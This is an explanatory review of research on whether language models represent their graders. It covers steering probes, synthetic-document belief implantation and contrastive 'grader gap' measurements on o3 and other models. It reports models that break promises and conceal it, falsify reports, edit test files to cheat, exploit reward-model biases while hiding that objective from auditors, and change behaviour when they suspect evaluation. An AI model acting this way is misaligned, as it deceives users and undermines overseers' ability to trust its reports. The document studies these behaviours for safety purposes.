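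Steering experiments need controls because a model that is writing badly may leave things out for that reason alone. In this experiment, suppressing any of the directions made the output somewhat worse in general, and suppressing one associated with sensitivity to monitoring made it much worse. Anthropic compared the results with steering in random directions, but excluded one random direction because it damaged the output so much.

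Steering gave less clear results on o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered it along a direction that contrasts evaluation with deployment, and the results varied from test to test. In some cases, pushing the model either way removed its misaligned actions. They concluded that this contrast isn't the concept that matters in o3. That is plausible, since a model that responds to possible monitoring would have reason to do so in both settings. It is also possible that any strong push disrupted the misaligned plan.

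### Whether metagaming is just careful reading

Some critics think the concept of metagaming makes ordinary inference look sinister. They argue that a language model receives only text, and any good reader tries to work out who wrote a text and what they wanted. If a task is impossible, or a supposed business computer has only one application on it, the most likely explanation is that someone has built a test. In their view, the boundary between the scenario and what lies outside it exists only in the researcher's mind, and a model would have to reason about what lies outside in order to avoid thinking about it.

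Much of this is right, and the researchers accept part of it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that metagaming is a broad category of useful reasoning and isn't harmful in itself. Counting instances of metagaming therefore doesn't measure misconduct. The researchers also looked for signs that the model had taken on a villainous persona, as some models do after training on bad behavior, and found none.

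But the objection doesn't explain the question-answering test, in which the model had the same information about being evaluated in both versions. If the model had only been trying to identify the source of the text, its reasoning should have changed in the same way in both. One could reply that a sensible reader spends more time on facts that affect a decision, and that being evaluated matters more when a good score has bad consequences. That seems a fair description, but it is close to what the evaluator-modeling explanation requires, which is that the model represents the evaluation and uses that representation to decide what to do.

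It doesn't matter much whether a model's inference about its grader is legitimate, because the same inference can be used to help or to mislead. For example, a tenant's adviser who correctly infers that the reader has only three minutes can use this to put the most important clause first or to hide a weak argument.

### Whether reward makes a model seek reward

Another objection is that training a model with a reward doesn't show that the model wants reward. Højmark and colleagues credit Turner (2022) with pointing out that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded output, even if that computation doesn't represent reward. For example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right rather than to pursue the coin or the reward.

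Turner's point is a good reason not to infer from results such as those of Wen and colleagues that a model represents its evaluator, since only the outputs suggest it there. But Turner's point is only that training need not produce such a representation, and sometimes it does. The o3 checkpoint that chose even numbers for a grader and the version of Opus 4.8 that worked out which requirement its grader could verify both represented the source of their score in some form.

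Yet the argument also applies to the reasoning itself. If transcripts in which a model lists "what the grader probably checks" tend to score well because any list of requirements helps to catch mistakes, training would make such lists more common. The word "grader" in them might have no more effect than the word "user" would. The lists would then reflect a habit of double-checking, although the mention of a grader may sound slightly alarming.

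This can't easily explain why reward fell when Anthropic suppressed Fable 5's representation of the grader, unless the suppressed direction also encoded the habit of checking. A cleaner way to distinguish the possibilities is to change what the model believes its grader wants and see whether its behavior changes to match, as Højmark and colleagues did.

### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

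Written reasoning may not reveal why a model did something. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not determine the reasons for o3's misaligned actions directly from its transcripts, even though the transcripts contained a lot of reasoning about reward and oversight. In one test, o3 was asked whether the question was part of a process developers use to oversee its behavior, and it answered incorrectly. It could have been concealing what it knew, but it could equally have been confused.

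In earlier work on the same model, Schoen and colleagues found that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" causally affected how often it misbehaved. Some of what a model writes about evaluation therefore affects what it does next, but this has to be shown case by case. The published transcripts are thus better evidence that a model can reason about graders than of how often such reasoning changes an answer.

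A model may represent its grader even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, models took some actions aimed at a grader without mentioning one in writing. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalizing models for writing about graders, or training against probes, might only teach them to avoid detection. Anthropic says it never used probe scores as a direct training signal for Mythos 5, which makes its later probe results easier to trust.

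### The missing evidence on human raters

These findings don't establish that training on human preferences teaches a model to represent the people who rate it. Højmark and colleagues chose coding partly because coding environments contain clear signs of what the grader checks. A model can find and read a test file, then learn from the result whether its guess was right. A chatbot trained on comparisons has no such file, and may need one less because confident, detailed and agreeable answers appeal to a wide range of raters.

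Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, just as a coding model might be most aware of it in code, but they report no experiment testing this. The ChatGPT sample gives the idea little support, with confirmed metagaming in only about three of every 10,000 turns. Anthropic found signs of unwritten grader awareness in text addressed to users as well as in code, and it uses crowd workers' preferences to improve its models. But the 5% figure combines all the reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether human preferences or automatic checks produced the awareness.

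Research on how models represent sycophancy doesn't fill the gap either. Jain and colleagues used activations to separate three kinds of sycophancy, but those activations contain information about the social pressure in a conversation, not about what a rater will approve of.

Researchers could study this with existing methods by training a probe for whether a reader is likely to check facts and using it to compare a chat model's activations before and after preference training. If the probe worked, they could steer the model toward representing a careful or a careless reader and ask people to judge its answers under a time limit. If the false positive rate rose when they steered toward a careless reader, but not when they steered in a random direction, that would be direct evidence of evaluator modeling in the setting where Wen and colleagues first reported that RLHF misleads people.

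## Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader

To change what a model believes about its grader, researchers train the model further on generated documents written as if the new belief were true, a method called synthetic document finetuning. They then check whether the model's answers change.

### A model taught about reward models

Marks and colleagues (2025) used such documents in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They built a model that exploits the biases of reward models so that auditors could practice looking for a hidden objective. Anthropic later repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, first training it on synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases. According to *When are concealment features learned*, a forum post that analyzes the replication, preference training then taught the model to exploit biases, and adversarial training taught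 it to resist interrogation.

The important question is whether a model exploits biases that it has only read about. Suppose a model is trained on documents that describe a grader's bias toward answers that quote a proverb and another toward answers that end with a question, but it is then rewarded only for quoting proverbs. If it has learned only a habit, it will quote proverbs. If it also starts ending its answers with questions, more often than a model that has only read the documents, it must have connected what it read with a broader aim of scoring well.

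Højmark and colleagues say the original result showed that models generalize to behave in line with the beliefs they were given about reward models. Anthropic likewise concluded from its generalization tests that the replicated model had internalized its objective.

A model can therefore learn a fact about its evaluator from one text and use it when answering an unrelated question. But Marks and colleagues gave the model both the knowledge and the training to exploit it, so their result doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces this behavior. Supplying the knowledge was less artificial than supplying the training, since a chatbot could learn similar facts from published research on length bias and sycophancy.

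Auditors can easily miss this kind of objective. Anthropic's replicated model withstood black-box red-teaming, in which auditors can only send prompts and read the replies. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated auditor uncovered 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had planted in test models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of planting such behaviors, using 56 models that don't disclose them when asked. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behavior. A model that learned from rewarded examples to exploit its evaluator might therefore be harder to catch than one that learned from documents.

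An earlier paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), studied whether models that learn sycophancy go on to other exploits, including tampering with their own reward. Such transfer suggests that a model has learned something broader than one trick. But testing for transfer is a weaker test of evaluator modeling, because a general willingness to cut corners would also transfer, and the experiment doesn't change the model's beliefs about the grader while keeping everything else the same.

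### Implanting a belief about a grader

Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure reward-seeking in models whose aims they didn't know. They began with Python style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list with an ordinary loop or a one-line list comprehension.

For each belief, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true. A language model extracted facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One document, a script for a programming video, claimed that solutions with list comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's code-quality checks. The researchers then trained the model being studied to predict the text of these documents, much as it had first learned from ordinary writing.

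The documents describe what someone rewards or prefers but never show an AI model complying. If they did, the model trained on them might simply imitate that behavior.

The researchers wrote documents about four authorities whose wishes a model might follow: an automatic OpenAI code grader, the people who use language models for programming, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. The legal documents described an invented "Digital Code Clarity Act" and served as a control, because a model writing Python has little reason to think about EU law.

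### Why one belief is not enough

In preliminary experiments, the researchers changed a model's beliefs one at a time. They used models they had trained to please a particular authority, so they knew what the result should be. They gave one model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, documents in which EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and it used list comprehensions.

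This is belief transfer. Because of it, the models changed their style by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test couldn't show whom a model was trying to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds another problem, which is that thousands of documents about list comprehensions may simply prime a model to use them.

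The contrastive design deals with both problems by training two copies of the model. One copy reads that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops. The other reads the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when users want them

The table uses invented rates to show what three kinds of model would do.

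| What the model follows | Comprehensions when the grader wants them | Comprehensions when users want them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Users' wishes | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| The grader's wishes | 90% | 20% | +70 points |

The documents for both copies cover the two styles equally, so any effect of simply mentioning a style should largely cancel out. The protection against belief transfer works only if the model has learned what the documents claim about users.

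### The honesty test

The most striking result comes from a test of whether a model keeps a promise. The model has to finish a programming task with a file-editing tool that requires administrator rights. A supervisor grants those rights only if the model promises never to use the tool, so the model can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about situations like this one. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished. They used an early and a late checkpoint from o3's reinforcement learning and ran about 300 attempts in each condition.

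| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke far fewer promises in the second condition, when the leadership wanted the task finished. It would have broken more if it had followed the leadership. Swapping the two authorities' preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint, compared with about 2 in the early one.

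The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they taught the model to lie. The documents made a large difference only when they described a grader that rewards honesty. The late checkpoint may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks, a sensible guess for a model trained on software tests.

In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate to well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. If they are right, this also happened in the late checkpoint but had little effect when the grader favored finishing the task.

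One published transcript shows how the late checkpoint could reach its decision. It recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, and that these would fail if it stopped. It made the promise, used the tool anyway, and didn't tell the user. (The researchers selected this transcript for effect.)

In a second test, a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. These are the clearest cases so far in which a belief about a grader helps cause a misleading output. However, the people misled are characters in the scenario, and the grader is a program that checks whether the work is finished, so the tests don't show a model fooling the evaluator that scores it.

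### Coding style over the course of training

In the broader style experiments, Højmark and colleagues finetuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints from the same o3 training run, one copy for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. They measured the gap in log-odds because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

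On average, the checkpoints sided with the grader against users, the leadership and EU law, and did so more as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, how strongly the checkpoints favored one over the other changed much less. So training did not simply make the model more responsive to any authority it read about.

The gaps grew unevenly across tasks. The researchers estimated the probability that each gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one. Averaged over all 14 tasks, this probability was essentially 100% for all three pairs that included the grader. On individual tasks, it exceeded 95% for 27 of the 42 combinations of task and pair. In a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability was only 17% for the gap between the grader and users, so that gap more likely shrank. On ordinary programming exercises,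 the evidence for an increase was weak for all three pairs.

The control gap between users and EU law probably rose too (with an estimated probability of 98%), though by less than the grader gaps. These probabilities account for chance variation in the sampled answers, but not for the variation that would come from generating new documents and training every copy again.

### Checking the method on models with known targets

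Researchers need to test a measurement like this on models whose targets they already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three such models from gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they instructed the model to serve that authority and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own goal, and trained the model on the result.

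On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. The model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. The model trained to please users did worse, with an average gap that slightly favored the grader on the other three kinds of task.

The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and training moved it toward users on all four kinds of task but didn't fully overcome that lean. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a positive grader gap alone doesn't show what a model was trained to pursue. Changes in the gap between versions of one model are better evidence, and the o3 result is such a change.

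The three models are also easy cases because they had learned to write explicitly about pleasing their authority. The researchers acknowledge that this training probably taught them surface patterns more than deep preferences.

A more demanding check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems they could cheat on. Both had learned to edit the files containing the tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training. The table gives the average grader gap for list comprehensions on short Python tasks.

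| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents did not mention test files or cheating, so a model that had learned only to edit test files should not have changed how it builds lists. Rewarding one kind of cheating therefore seems to have made the models, especially gpt-oss-120b, more responsive to their beliefs about graders in general. Unlike the model that Marks and colleagues built, these models were not taught about graders before the training that rewarded their exploits. This is the best evidence that reward alone can strengthen evaluator modeling, although gpt-oss-120b clearly did some of it beforehand.

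The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less strongly. The change may also be smaller because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, while Kimi comes from another developer.

### When a model recalls only the grader

The contrastive design assumes that both implanted beliefs influence the model while it works. When the researchers asked the o3 checkpoints directly who preferred what, they answered accurately about the grader and mostly accurately about the other authorities. In the checkpoints' written reasoning during tasks, though, the preferences they mentioned were almost always the grader's.

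This weakens the protection against belief transfer. A model that remembers that graders like single quotes, but not that the leadership wants double quotes, could again assume that everyone likes single quotes. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled only the grader's preference and followed it. Its reasoning was explicitly about scoring well, so belief transfer doesn't explain that case. Most attempts contain no such reasoning, so it is hard to tell how often the model was choosing between two authorities.

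Later checkpoints also wrote about the documents' claims more often, with the rate rising from roughly 1% to 11% in the longest fifth of reasoning traces on ten of the tasks. The growing gap might therefore reflect better recall rather than a stronger motivation to satisfy the grader. However, the gap still grew when the researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. For each pair that included the grader, the estimated probability that the gap grew was at least 99.7%.

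That check uses very little data from the early checkpoint, since it kept at most 1.1% of the attempts on each of those ten tasks. It may also remove part of what the researchers want to measure. A model that thinks of its grader more often while working is arguably more reward-seeking for that reason, because a belief that rarely comes to mind usually has less influence.

Poor recall can also hide reward-seeking. After training on both sets of documents, one of the models with a known target answered correctly about EU law's preference only 27% of the time. When Højmark and colleagues trained it on the EU documents alone, it answered correctly every time, so the competing documents had interfered. They had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the results became reliable. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the training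 may not have given it the intended beliefs.

### Side effects of the documents

The conclusion is about the models before they read thousands of false documents, but every measurement supporting it was taken afterward, and reading the documents can change how a model behaves. Models trained to please one authority chose the action that suited it in 67–72% of test cases before reading the documents and in 37–46% afterward. Even then, they chose that action about three times as often as the action that suited either of the other two authorities.

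The gpt-oss-120b reward hacker also changed after the documents, editing test files in only 2% of attempts, the same rate as the ordinary model. But it still cheated in other ways. In 39% of attempts, it passed a test that no program could pass without cheating, compared with 16% for the ordinary model.

Random variation between training runs is probably a smaller problem. The researchers trained a smaller model five times on different samples of the same documents, and its rate of list comprehensions varied by only four to six points. But any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, so entirely new documents might produce more variation.

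A model could also work out that the documents are false. The researchers scanned about 80,000 attempts for signs of suspicion and found one in which a model wondered whether the information about the grader was a red herring. The scan could detect only written doubts. More capable models may notice the deception more often, and the researchers aren't sure the method will keep working on them.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that implanting beliefs in models through synthetic document finetuning doesn't protect them against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. In this kind of misalignment, a model that learns to cheat on its tasks starts to behave badly elsewhere too.

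### The same test in a prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints leaned toward that preference, but the lean didn't consistently grow from the early checkpoint to the later one. In many comparisons it was larger in the early checkpoint.

The results also depended on small changes in wording. When the conflicting preferences appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. After the researchers added a short label mentioning a "subtle bug", the model went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In some attempts, it treated the stated conflict as a test and chose the answer it thought was expected.

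The researchers conclude that a prompt can reveal reward-seeking but can't measure how much of it a model has. They attribute the failure mainly to metagaming, which rose between the two checkpoints. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken any prompt's effect.

A skeptic could object that the two methods disagreed and the researchers trusted the one that matched their expectations. They had predicted that reward-seeking would increase during training, and they count the prompt method's failure to find an increase as evidence against it. The best reply is that the results from Redwood's models support the document method without any assumption about o3. But those results can't establish that the document method ranks the o3 checkpoints correctly.

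### From automatic graders to human raters

The o3 checkpoints came from a single training run and had no safety training, so the released model might respond differently. The documents described an automatic grader, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems, so the results don't show that RLHF makes a chatbot respond to beliefs about human raters.

The same design could test that. Researchers would take checkpoints of a chatbot from before, during and after preference training, and train two copies of each checkpoint on different documents. One set of documents would claim that paid annotators prefer answers written as lists while users prefer paragraphs, and the other set would claim the reverse. If the chatbot had learned only a habit of writing lists, both copies would write them equally often. If preference training had taught it to follow raters, its tendency to favor annotators'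 preferences over users' should grow from checkpoint to checkpoint. As a control, researchers could compare users with, say, the company's leadership, and that gap should stay about the same.

An experiment on misleading answers would need the documents to describe what annotators check. In the tenant's lease, for example, clause 3 seems to bind her for two years, but clause 14 lets her leave early. One copy of the model would read that annotators only look up quotations, and the other that they read the whole source text. Both would read that users want correct answers. The researchers would then give both copies leases that the original model can interpret correctly, and count how often each wrongly says the tenant can't leave early while accurately quoting a clause like clause 3. People would have three minutes to judge each answer.

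If the model gives such answers out of fixed habit, both copies should give them equally often. If it adapts to what it thinks its raters check, the copy that expects raters to look quickly at the quotations should give such answers more often. But documents about thorough annotators might also make a model more thorough just by mentioning careful reading. To test for this, a third copy could be given texts about people who study whole documents but never rate a chatbot, such as archivists.

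Belief transfer would be a bigger problem than it was in the coding experiments. Annotators are people, so a model that learns what they like could reasonably conclude that users like it too. The documents would need to explain why the two groups differ, perhaps because annotators follow company guidelines and work under time pressure. When a company trains on its users' ratings, the users are the evaluators, so the documents can't contrast the two groups. They could instead contrast what users rate highly during a conversation with what those users later find helpful.

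Nobody appears to have published such an experiment as of October 2026, although Højmark and colleagues write that contrastive documents could be used to study tendencies other than reward-seeking. Marks and colleagues' model comes closest, because it was trained on documents about reward models, which learn from people's comparisons. To test ordinary RLHF, researchers would have to give those documents to a chatbot that had been through normal preference training but had not been taught to exploit biases, and see whether it exploited them anyway.
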